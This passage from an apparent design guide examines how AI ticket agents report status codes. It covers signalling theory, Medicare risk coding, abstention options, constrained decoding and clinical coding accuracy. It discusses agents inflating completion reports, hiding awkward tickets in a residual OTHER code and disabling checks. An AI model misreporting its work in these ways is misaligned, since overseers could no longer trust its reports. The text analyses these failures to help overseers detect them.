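With b = 0.05, an agent that has finished 60% of a job wants the supervisor to act as though it had finished 65%. Exact reporting can't last under these conditions, because if the supervisor believed the reports, the agent would add five points every time, and the supervisor would learn to subtract them. The agent can still report coarse codes honestly, because moving up a whole code would make the supervisor overestimate the work by more than the agent wants.

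In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the agent reveals only which of several intervals contains θ. The supervisor's best response is the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two midpoints, and working this through shows that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, the lengths add up to

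NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, N(N − 1) must be less than 10, which allows at most three codes. With b = 0.01, it must be less than 50, which allows at most seven. Once b reaches 0.25, no code conveys anything. The codes also cover unequal ranges. With b = 0.05 and three codes, the lowest covers 0 to 0.13, the middle one 0.13 to 0.47, and the highest everything above 0.47, so an agent that has done half the job would send the same code as one that has finished it. Even if the designer listed ten codes, the supervisor would learn no more than three could convey.

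These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The sender knows the state exactly, both sides know b and reason strategically, they deal with each other only once, and the receiver can't commit in advance to a way of responding. A language model may not reason about its supervisor, although training that rewards favourable reports could produce a similar bias. Nobody has a reliable way to measure b for a deployed agent, so designers can't use the formula to choose the length of a real code list. The formula still gives them a reason to doubt a ten-point scale on which an agent rates its own success.

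The limit doesn't apply to verifiable reports, because the agent can't send any message it likes. If the agent can attach a test log that the supervisor can authenticate, an agent that has finished everything will attach it, since silence would group it with agents that have done less. The supervisor can then infer unfinished work from silence, so an agent that has finished 95% of the work does better by proving it, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level of completion. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981. It requires that the agent have proof of its state and that the supervisor know the agent has this proof. The supervisor can establish whether CHECK_DISABLED applies without the agent's cooperation, because the program around the agent can compare the settings.

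### One code or several

A single ticket can involve a working fix, a disabled check and an unrelated security fault. If the agent may choose only one category, it decides which of the three the supervisor hears about. A rule that ranks the categories removes that choice, but the supervisor still doesn't learn the other two facts.

Medicare's risk categories allow several codes per patient and rank the related ones. Pope and colleagues illustrate this with a 79-year-old woman on a low income who has had a heart attack and also has angina, chronic lung disease, kidney failure, chest pain and a sprained ankle. Her heart attack, lung disease and kidney failure each add to the predicted cost. Angina adds nothing because the heart attack is a more severe form of the same disease, and the formula ignores the chest pain and the ankle. Her predicted cost is

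$2,562 (age and sex) + $616 (low income) + $1,885 (heart attack) + $1,936 (lung disease) + $2,908 (kidney failure) = $9,907

In this way, fewer than 200 weights can set payments for tens of thousands of combinations of illnesses. The ranking also serves the sixth principle, that extra codes for the same condition should not increase payment. For tickets, one field could record the worst testing problem, with CHECK_DISABLED ranked above PARTLY_TESTED. A second field could record whether the agent found a security fault. Two short lists would then cover all six combinations.

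The seventh principle is that recording an additional diagnosis should never lower a payment. Similarly, an agent should never score worse for reporting a disabled check than for hiding it in an otherwise identical run.

### Residual and "unable to judge" codes

An agent may have trouble choosing a code because none fits or because it can't tell which one does. A supervisor deals with the first problem by changing the list and the second by supplying information or reviewing the ticket, so a single OTHER code combines two problems that need different responses. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point about political questionnaires, where a middle answer such as "maybe" differs from an option to decline. They separately model whether a language model answered and what it answered. An agent's list could have NOT_LISTED for when no code fits and CANNOT_JUDGE for when the agent can't tell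 which one does.

A model offered these codes won't necessarily use them well. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,000 logic questions that had definite true-or-false answers, first with only those two options and then with "Unknown" as a third. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions. When an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" replaced "Unknown", the models chose it almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

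When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions the models had used it on, the models got about 66% of them right. Guessing would have got 50%, so the models could probably work out the answer to about a third of these questions and were guessing at the rest. The drop in accuracy also counts every "Unknown" as an error. Of the questions the models chose to answer, they got about 91% right, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. A supervisor who loses more from a wrong code than from a missing one might accept fewer answers in exchange for greater accuracy.

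The models correctly chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the questions that the premises left open. But if an agent behaved the same way on 1,000 tickets, of which 100 were impossible to judge, it would mark about 85 of those 100 as CANNOT_JUDGE, and also about 310 of the other 900. Nearly four in five of its CANNOT_JUDGE codes would be unnecessary.

On questions with four substantive options, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The small drop may not be due to the longer list, because those questions came from different tests, in subjects such as medicine and general science. Ling and colleagues found that larger models in one family overused "Unknown" less after instruction training.

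Older models had the opposite fault when the list lacked a correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions in which "None of the above" replaced the correct answer. Performance dropped by 30 to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to normal. The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in business ethics, probably because a model that has calculated an answer can check it against the list, while a model that compares the options tends to pick the best of them.

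Training can correct this fault but introduce the other. After training on such questions, a small Llama model improved from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was the right answer, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong answer. The option's wording also mattered. Without this training, the same model scored 32.3% with "None of the above" and 13.4% with "Answer not found".

Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 questions drawn from Arctic research papers, each with an option to abstain. One version of each question included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. When the correct answer was present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing it raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage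 points, and the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Terra still chose a wrong answer 98.5% of the time when no correct answer was available.

A model that doesn't know the answer may be right to abstain, even when the correct answer is one of the options. Software also wrote and checked the questions, without review by Arctic experts. Even so, an organisation that moved its ticket agent from one model to another could see CANNOT_JUDGE rise from almost none to more than half of all reports with no change in the tickets. It would need to test each new model on tickets whose true state it already knew before drawing conclusions from the count.

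### What a full residual category means

A residual category that keeps growing often means the list lacks a code. In the ticket example, half of the OTHER tickets are contradictory requests. If someone can settle these by calling the requester, the list should have a code that sends such tickets to whoever makes the calls.

A residual category can also hide awkward tickets. If supervisors count BLOCKED tickets against an agent and nobody reads OTHER, training or selection on those counts will favour agents that put awkward tickets in OTHER. Growth in OTHER can also hide them, because a supervisor who reads all 2,000 tickets there would probably not read all 8,000 if it grew that large.

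The number of tickets coded OTHER doesn't show whether the list is poor or the agent is concealing something. To find out, overseers can re-code a random sample of those tickets from the full record. If most of them fit an existing code, the agent is misusing OTHER, deliberately or not. If many share a situation that the list doesn't cover, the list needs another code. If they are unusual and unrelated, the agent is using OTHER as intended.

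Medicare discourages vague codes by paying less for them. The fifth principle groups them with milder, cheaper conditions, and V28 moved "other" and "unspecified" diseases of the blood vessels into a category that pays nothing. This gives doctors a reason to be specific when they know more than they have written. A similar penalty could push an agent to put cases that really are unusual into codes that don't fit, much as Schuman and Presser's respondents chose "accomplishment" when their own answer was missing. Asking the agent to explain each OTHER code in one sentence is a gentler deterrent, and the explanations can help the supervisor revise the list.

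### When to revise the list

A list needs revision when the decisions it serves change, when the residual category fills with one kind of case, or when the work has changed. CMS found that its previous formula, built on costs from 2015, predicted only 97.4% of actual spending in 2019. The average cost of a patient with multiple sclerosis had risen by 24.2% in that time. In October 2015, American doctors had also switched to a new edition of the diagnosis codes, which was far more detailed than the edition CMS had used to build its categories.

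Revising categories also has drawbacks. Insurers complained that they had too little time to study V28, and CMS answered that waiting would make the eventual jump in payments larger. CMS published the new category of every diagnosis code, released software for calculating scores, and phased the change in over three years by blending old and new scores, with the new formula counting for 33% of each score in 2024.

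CMS also records some distinctions without paying differently for them. V28 splits heart failure into five categories but gives three of them the same weight while the agency watches how insurers use them. Two stages of moderate kidney disease have separate categories but equal weights because CMS did not yet have enough data to price them separately. Developers can introduce CHECK_DISABLED the same way, by recording it for a few months before any score depends on it.

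Every revision makes old and new counts harder to compare. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* describes this problem for researchers who applied V28 to records from before October 2022, when an update to the diagnosis codes split dementia by severity. The V28 software did not include the retired codes, so the researchers had to add the old dementia codes by hand. An organisation that keeps the full record and stores the list version with each code can re-code a sample of old tickets under the new rules and see how much of a change in the counts comes from the revised list.

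## Getting an agent to emit codes without degrading its work

Once the code list is ready, the agent has to report in a form that software can read. Developers can write a prompt that asks for the code, require a tool call or a fixed data structure, or block the model from writing anything else.

### Three ways to obtain a code

The simplest method is to define the codes in the prompt and tell the agent to end with one of them. Developers often ask for the code in JSON, a text format that labels each value, as in {"code": "DONE"}. The model can still write something else, such as "Done, mostly". In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for answers in JSON and three other formats. When they relied on the prompt alone, only 55.7% of the outputs had the right format.

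A developer can instead give the agent a tool, say report_status, that takes a code as its argument, and set the software to require a call to it. Another option is a JSON schema, which lists the permitted fields and values. OpenAI presented this option for replies that aren't tool calls in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), and promised that outputs would match the schema when the developer turned on the strict setting. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not particular fields or values, so it would accept {"code": "NEARLY"}. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* recommends schemas over JSON mode wherever possible.

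Constrained decoding enforces the format as the model writes by blocking every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break it. Serving software often uses it to enforce a schema, and developers who run their own models can apply it directly. In Lee and colleagues' tests, constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted outputs to 92.2%.

### Token masking with three codes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding first applies a mask, which sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to one again:

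new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

Suppose an agent has fixed a ticket but lacks permission to run the final check, so the correct code is BLOCKED. It has written `{"code": "` and must choose the next token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| DONE | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| BLOCK | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| OTHER | 0.05 | 0.10 |
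| PART | 0.40 | 0 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | 0 |

The model's most likely token was PART, the start of PARTLY_TESTED, which isn't on the list. Masking removes PART and shares its probability among the allowed tokens. Their probabilities add up to 0.5, so masking doubles each of them. If the software picks BLOCK, the mask allows only ED next, and then the closing quotation mark. The agent now reports a valid code every time, but it is the wrong code 70% of the time.

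Masking also considers only one token at a time. Suppose that five sixths of the 0.30 probability on DONE belonged to a longer phrase, DONE_EXCEPT_FINAL_CHECK. The exact code DONE would then have a probability of only 0.05, against 0.15 for BLOCKED. Masking would still make DONE twice as likely as BLOCKED, because it would count the full 0.30. Some methods weigh complete outputs instead, but they can only approximate the right probabilities for long texts. With three short codes, software can compute the probability of each complete code and compare them.

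Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and the format allows the correct answer. Masking divides the probability of each token in that answer by the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step. This total is at most one, so the probability of the whole answer can't fall. In the example, the chance of BLOCKED rises from 0.15 to 0.30.

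The mask also raises the chance of a valid but wrong code from 0.10 to 0.70. Without it, three quarters of the reports would have been unreadable. In the proof, an unreadable answer is no better than a wrong one, but a supervisor has reason to prefer the unreadable one, because it prompts someone to look at the ticket and a false DONE does not.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared order-taking agents with and without an enforced schema. The strongest model tested, a version of gpt-oss-120b, got the content right 83.0% of the time with a prompt alone and 81.3% with the schema, a difference that could be chance. The schema helped a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, reducing its rate of unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. The paper recommends that software never execute a transaction just because the model's output fits the schema.

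### The 2024 dispute over reasoning

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether a required format also makes a model reason less well. That year, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues) reported a significant decline in reasoning among small and medium-sized models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 23% when it also specified the fields. Much of that drop may have come from unreadable answers, since 60% of the model's JSON answers to these problems failed to parse.

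In another of their tests, models had to join the last letters of four names. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered before reasoning. On tasks that involved choosing from a list, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diseases. Picking a status code is more like these tasks than like a mathematics problem, although an agent may need to reason about a long record before it can pick.

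Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts for free and structured answers had differed. One of the structured prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing fields. Kurt works for .txt, a company that sells structured generation, but published the code for a rerun with one of the original models, Llama 3 8B. With better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher than free text on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%.

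Kurt also showed that scores depend heavily on how researchers extract an answer from free text. The same recorded responses to the letter task scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% when another language model read them, and 61% with a more flexible pattern. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found in further tests that structured output did lower GPT-4o-mini's performance on some tasks, while the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were mixed.

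### What the 2026 studies compared

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it through constrained decoding. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. On the three reasoning tasks, asking for a format lowered the accuracy of the six open-weight models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 already showed it when the format was requested but not enforced.

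Most of the structured answers were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when their length changed a lot. This suggests that some models cut their working short when asked for a format. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing a format could still hurt performance. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points in mathematics when constrained decoding forced it to use XML, another labelled text format, because it filled the answer field with placeholders.

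Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much worse result for the same Claude Haiku 4.5. On 100 hard mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the instructions required JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, from 89.3% to 88.7%. However, a later rerun of the same JSON condition gave only 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the company's servers.

Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required the model to fill in its understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach and every step. Nearly half of Haiku's answers hit the length limit before finishing. Quadrupling the limit raised its score to 84.0%. With a lighter schema that had only one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3%. Truncation can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 28-point loss, since none of its answers hit the limit. But a status report needs only a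 short schema, and with the lighter one GPT-4o-mini did about as well as it did in free text.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Across three models and five kinds of task, enforcing a JSON schema instead of just asking for JSON raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. These accuracy figures include correct answers inside malformed JSON. When only answers that software could use are counted, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. This average drop is small because two Qwen models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points, while a third model, which often failed to write valid JSON without enforcement, gained.

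In another of Ray's tests, a small Qwen model had to book calendar meetings. All its bookings were valid with or without an enforced schema, but enforcing the schema lowered the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. The errors, which a calendar program would have accepted, were nearly all wrong durations, such as a 30-minute meeting booked for 180 minutes.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, masking alone can't cause such a loss, so either one of those conditions wasn't met or the software had a fault. For example, the enforced schema might have allowed fewer layouts than the validity check accepted. Ray doesn't identify the cause but found that one model's accuracy on other tasks changed with the serving software.

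Nguyen and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with and without constrained decoding, while keeping the prompt and expected format fixed. Constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding throughout. Many of the largest gains came from correcting the format of answers. Gemma2-9B's score on school mathematics rose from 0% to 86.7% because almost none of its unconstrained answers had exactly the required format. The researchers rejected even correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in code-formatting marks.

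Other gains came from ruling out impossible answers. On the letter task, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". Requiring exactly four letters produced "oyaa". This kind of constraint added as much as 17.4 points. In a test much closer to status reporting, four models labelled film reviews as Positive or Negative. Restricting their output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

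| Study | What it compared | A correct answer in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Free text, a requested format and an enforced format | Usually counted as right |
| Fan | Free text and detailed JSON instructions | Did not arise |
| Ray | Requested JSON and enforced JSON | Right on one measure, wrong on another |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same prompt and format, with and without masking | Counted as wrong |

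These differences explain much of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues show that masking does no harm when nothing else changes, but developers who adopt a schema usually change the prompt too, and often how much the model writes before answering. Their own results show that this kind of change can hurt performance. With constrained decoding on in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on the letter task when it reasoned inside the JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text first. The gap was much smaller for the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 93.3% and 95.7% respectively.

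### Reasoning before the code

A model writes from left to right, and each token depends on the ones before it. If a schema puts "code" before "reason", the model chooses the code first, and nothing it writes afterwards can change that choice. An agent that writes DONE and then recalls that it never ran the final check has already given the wrong code. If "reason" comes first, the agent can mention a missing permission and then choose BLOCKED. The worked example in OpenAI's guide uses this order, listing the steps for solving an equation before the final answer.

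Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested this on a task much like status coding. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories with meaningless names, so they had to rely on the definitions. Requiring a reasoning field before the label raised GPT-4.1's score from 77% to 98%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 54% to 78%, and GPT-5.4's, with built-in reasoning off, from 80% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 82% to 99% even with its built-in reasoning on. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already scored between 98% and 100% without the field. The test set was small and covered one task, but every model with room to improve made large gains.

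Requiring an immediate answer can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on hard problems. When Fan's schema had only an answer field, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17.0%, compared with 58.7% when the schema also had a reasoning field. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini lost much less accuracy or none. But forcing GPT-4o-mini to call a tool cut its accuracy from 60% to 10%, because its replies contained only the tool's arguments, with no reasoning before them. Making the call optional restored the accuracy, but the model then used the tool in only 8 of 100 replies, too few for a supervisor who needs a code for every ticket.

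Separating the two steps avoids this choice. The model first reasons in ordinary text, and a second request converts its conclusion into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy over doing both at once in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting models reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved 43 but worsened 11. In Fan's tests, reasoning first and formatting later in the same reply recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Ray found the same pattern in very small models, which scored 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a field for reasoning and 40.7% when formatting came last.

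A second request takes extra time and computation. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, avoid this request by letting the model write freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, which starts constrained decoding. In the group's later experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

### The reporting step in an agent

An enforced schema can prevent an agent from doing the work it is supposed to report. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed that an agent in commercial use stopped calling its tools whenever its developers also required JSON output. They traced the problem through one widely used serving program and found that the model began each tool call with an angle bracket, which the schema's mask blocked. The agent therefore couldn't call a tool even when its instructions required it.

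The outputs still fitted the schema, but some had empty fields, and one gave "Simulated Web Search Results" as a company's background. A ticket agent with this fault could report DONE without having opened a file. Li and colleagues address this by letting the agent use its tools without the schema and applying the schema only to the final response.

The evidence supports having the ticket agent report only after it has finished working. The program first asks the agent to describe in ordinary text what it did, which checks ran and which code's definition fits. It then asks for the code alone, keeping that text in the agent's context and using a schema that allows only the listed codes. The length limit must leave room for both parts, and if the reply is cut off or contains no code, the program should record a missing report instead of filling in a default. Keeping the text also lets overseers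 check the code against it.

The advice to reason first applies to the report, not necessarily to every action. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that when Llama models had to reason before deciding whether to use a tool, they wrote that they intended to call one but almost never produced a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

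### Small models and strong ones

The largest losses in these studies come from small, open or older models, or from long schemas and tight length limits. Evidence of harm in stronger models is weaker. On 133 problems from a mathematics competition, Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with the long JSON instructions. That gap could be chance, and it narrowed to 2.3 points when the model used extended reasoning. Fan didn't test constrained decoding, and the closed models that Lee and colleagues tested were mostly small, cheap versions. The strongest models in any of the studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were tested only on Lin's sorting task, and companies have since released newer ones. For such models, putting the reasoning first is an easy precaution, but the studies have so far measured little benefit from it.

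Even strong models are sensitive to the definitions in a schema. A schema can include a description of each field, and developers sometimes define the codes both there and in the prompt. Lin put correct definitions in the prompt but swapped those in the schema, so that each label had another label's meaning. GPT-5.5's score fell from 100% to 73%, and turning on its built-in reasoning raised it only to 76%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 100% to 93%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 53% to 7%.

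Real mismatches are usually milder, but they are easy to create when someone revises a code list. If the new prompt requires every check to stay switched on for DONE but the schema still has the old definition, the agent may follow either one, and all its reports will pass validation. Lin recommends generating both the prompt and the schema from a single set of definitions. Developers can find out how much weight a new model gives to the schema by sending it fewer than 100 requests, some with matching definitions and some with deliberately conflicting ones.

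## How accurate clinical codes are, from human coders and language models

A report can pass every format check and still contain the wrong code, so someone has to compare the codes with the cases they describe. Hospital researchers have done this for decades by having reviewers re-code a sample of stays from the charts and counting how often the new codes match the originals. The agreement rate depends heavily on what they count.

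### Sepsis in 1,000 hospital stays

In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023) checked how well ten German hospitals coded sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Physicians read 10,334 charts from 2015 to 2017. The researchers drew equal numbers from groups defined by intensive care, length of stay and year, because a simple random sample would have contained few sepsis cases. They then weighted the results to represent all patients.

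They found severe sepsis, in which organs stop working properly, in 3.3% of stays. The hospitals had coded it in 1.4%. Scaled to 1,000 stays and rounded, the results look like this:

| | Severe sepsis in chart | No severe sepsis in chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Not coded | 22 | 965 | 987 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that have the code, here 11 of 33 (about a third). Positive predictive value is the share of coded cases that are correct, here 11 of 13 (about 85%). A doctor who sees the code can be fairly sure that the patient had severe sepsis, but a missing code is much weaker evidence that the patient did not.

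Overall accuracy counts every agreement, including the 965 patients who had neither the condition nor the code:

accuracy = (11 + 965) / 1,000 = 97.6%

That looks excellent, but a hospital that never coded severe sepsis at all would score 96.7%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

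Chance agreement is how often the hospital and the reviewers would agree if each assigned the code to as many stays as they really did, but picked the stays at random. Both would assign it in 0.013 × 0.033 of stays and neither would in 0.987 × 0.967, which adds up to 0.955. Kappa is then (0.976 − 0.955) / (1 − 0.955), or about 0.47. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0, which is also the score of the hospital that never uses the code. Kappa treats the two sides alike, so unlike sensitivity and positive predictive value, it can't show that nearly all the disagreements here are missed cases.

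The accuracy of these measures depends on the quality of the chart review. Before the main study, two physicians at each hospital reviewed the same 40 charts, and they agreed closely on which patients had severe sepsis (0.89 on a robust alternative to kappa). They couldn't see the billing data, but they could see any codes that appeared in the charts, so they weren't fully blind to the hospital's coding.

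The missed cases also distorted comparisons. Sensitivity ranged from 10.7% at one hospital to 58.5% at another. Of the patients with a code for severe sepsis, 41.9% died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all patients who had it, because hospitals more often coded the sickest patients. When Schwarzkopf and colleagues calculated each hospital's death rate from sepsis, adjusted for how ill its patients were, the rates based on codes barely correlated with those based on charts (0.09), so the codes were of little use for finding the hospitals with the worst sepsis care.

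Researchers can find more sepsis cases by also counting patients who have one code for an infection and another for organ failure. In the German data, this raised sensitivity to 72.7% but lowered positive predictive value to 35.0%. In 1,000 stays, researchers using this method would find 24 of the 33 true cases, along with about 45 false ones. The method is therefore poor for counting sepsis cases, though reasonable for choosing which charts to read.

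Sweden has the same problem. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, a systematic review, includes Swedish results in which sensitivity ranged from 17% to 53%, depending on the codes and the patients.

### Averages across many conditions

Coding as a whole looks more accurate than sepsis coding. *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (2012) covers 32 studies of routine hospital data in Great Britain, of which 25 compared the data with case or operation notes. Their median accuracy was 83.2%, and the middle half of the results ran from 67.3% to 92.1%. The medians were 80.3% for diagnoses and 84.2% for procedures. In an earlier British review (Campbell and colleagues, 2001), the medians for one group of studies were 91% for diagnoses and 69.5% for procedures. These results vary too much to assume that either kind of code is generally more reliable.

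The 2012 review also compared studies from before and after 2002, when the health service began to introduce Payment by Results, which ties a hospital's income to the cases it codes. Median accuracy for primary diagnoses rose from 73.8% to 96.0%. Hospitals paid this way have good reason to train coders and check their work. But these were separate studies from different periods, so better record systems or easier cases could account for part of the rise. The percentages also don't show whether the remaining errors tended to increase payments.

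The review concludes that the data are sound enough for research and management. That may be true of common diagnoses, but a median across many conditions is little help to someone interested in only one, as the sepsis results show.

American studies vary even more. O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Diagnoses*, cite error rates of 20% to 80% from the 1970s and 0% to 70% from the 1990s. They attribute the spread largely to differences in method, because researchers studied different conditions and compared different numbers of digits in the diagnosis codes. Each further digit makes a code more specific, so a study that compares whole codes will find more errors than one that compares only the first three digits.

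### Where errors enter

Many errors occur before a coder opens the chart. O'Malley and colleagues describe a patient with a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. The patient may mention a headache but not the dizziness, or may not have noticed a slight disturbance of vision. At the time, no blood test or scan could confirm the attack, so the diagnosis depended on the doctor's skill and thoroughness. Studies in which doctors assessed the same patients found kappas of just over 0.40 and agreement of 57%.

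A correct diagnosis can lead to different codes depending on how the doctor words it. For the same stroke, one doctor may write "intracerebral hemorrhage", which is code 431 in the ninth edition of the ICD, and another may write "cerebrovascular accident", which is code 436. Doctors also leave things out, and such omissions accounted for more than 40% of physicians' errors in a 1985 study of 1,829 records from US veterans' hospitals.

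Coders then add errors. A patient with kidney failure and high blood pressure may need a single code that covers both, but a novice would enter two. Coders may also put the right diagnoses in the wrong order, which changes the principal diagnosis, or start work before the chart is complete. In one study, 11 experienced coders reviewed 471 records, knowing that someone would check their work. All of them still differed in at least one field on more than half of the records. The physician who finally confirms the codes may be too busy to read them closely.

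A second analysis of the German charts, *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* (Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues, 2025), shows how much each stage contributes. The word "sepsis" appeared in only 49.8% of the charts of patients who met the criteria for severe sepsis. Hospitals coded severe sepsis for 56.2% of the patients whose charts contained the word and 5.5% of the others.

About 690 of every 1,000 patients with severe sepsis did not get the code. Around 470 of them had charts that never mentioned sepsis, and better coders could have done little about those without querying the physicians. The other 220 or so had charts that mentioned it, but the hospital still didn't code it. Thomas-Rüddel and colleagues doubt that training alone would solve the problem, and suggest that insurers' refusals to pay for poorly documented sepsis may discourage hospitals from coding it.

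The reviewers found the unnamed cases because they applied the sepsis criteria to the clinical information in each chart instead of relying on the physician's summary. For the same reason, someone re-coding the ticket agent's work should read its tool results as well as the agent's own description.

Even a full chart can't reveal every wrong diagnosis, because it omits any symptom the doctor never asked about. *Assessing the accuracy of administrative data in health information systems* describes a study that avoided this problem by using standardised patients, people trained to present a particular condition. They made unannounced visits to clinics at three sites in 2002, and the researchers examined the 348 resulting records. Because the researchers knew the correct diagnosis in advance, they could tell whether an error in the database came from the physician, a missing form or an incorrectly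 completed form. Developers can test an agent in a similar way by giving it tickets whose true state they have set up themselves.

### Language models as coders

A language model asked for a diagnosis code from memory has to reproduce an arbitrary string from a list of about 72,000. Soroush and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024) that models were bad at this. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and benchmarks in which models without special tools gave the exact code only 30% to 45% of the time and often gave codes that don't exist.

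Most later studies use the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (computer scientists call these recall and precision). It ignores the cases that both sides correctly left uncoded:

F1 = 2 × correct codes / (2 × correct codes + false codes + missed codes)

The German hospitals' coding of severe sepsis was 97.6% accurate, but it would score 22 / (22 + 2 + 22), or 48 out of 100.

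Many of the models' errors were near misses. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) tested models on outpatient notes that had been coded by two experts and then settled by arbitration. The best model with a simple prompt, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 43.0. Its score rose to 53.8 when the researchers also accepted codes from the same branch of the list, up to two levels above the exact code. A near miss can still be a serious error. For example, I11.0 means hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, and I11.9 means the same disease without heart failure.

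Models avoid much of the memory problem when they look codes up. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, gave 33 models a list of search results for each of 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese and asked them to pick a code for primary care. Twenty-eight scored above 80, and the best reached 87. But always taking the first search result scored 80, so most of the models' performance came from the search engine. The task was also much easier than coding a hospital stay, because each phrase needed only one code from a list of about 1,300. Cook and colleagues report that models that looked codes up have matched or beaten human coders on emergency department records.

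*Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of agents that follows the steps British coders learn. The first agent picks out passages that might justify a code, the second looks them up in the alphabetical index, the third checks the candidates against the official guidelines, and the last resolves conflicts and puts the codes in order. Choosing from about 1,000 codes, the pipeline scored 43 on hospital charts. An older kind of classifier, trained on records from the same hospital, scored 48, though the pipeline did better on rare codes. Neither system got the complete set of codes right for more than about 2% of charts.

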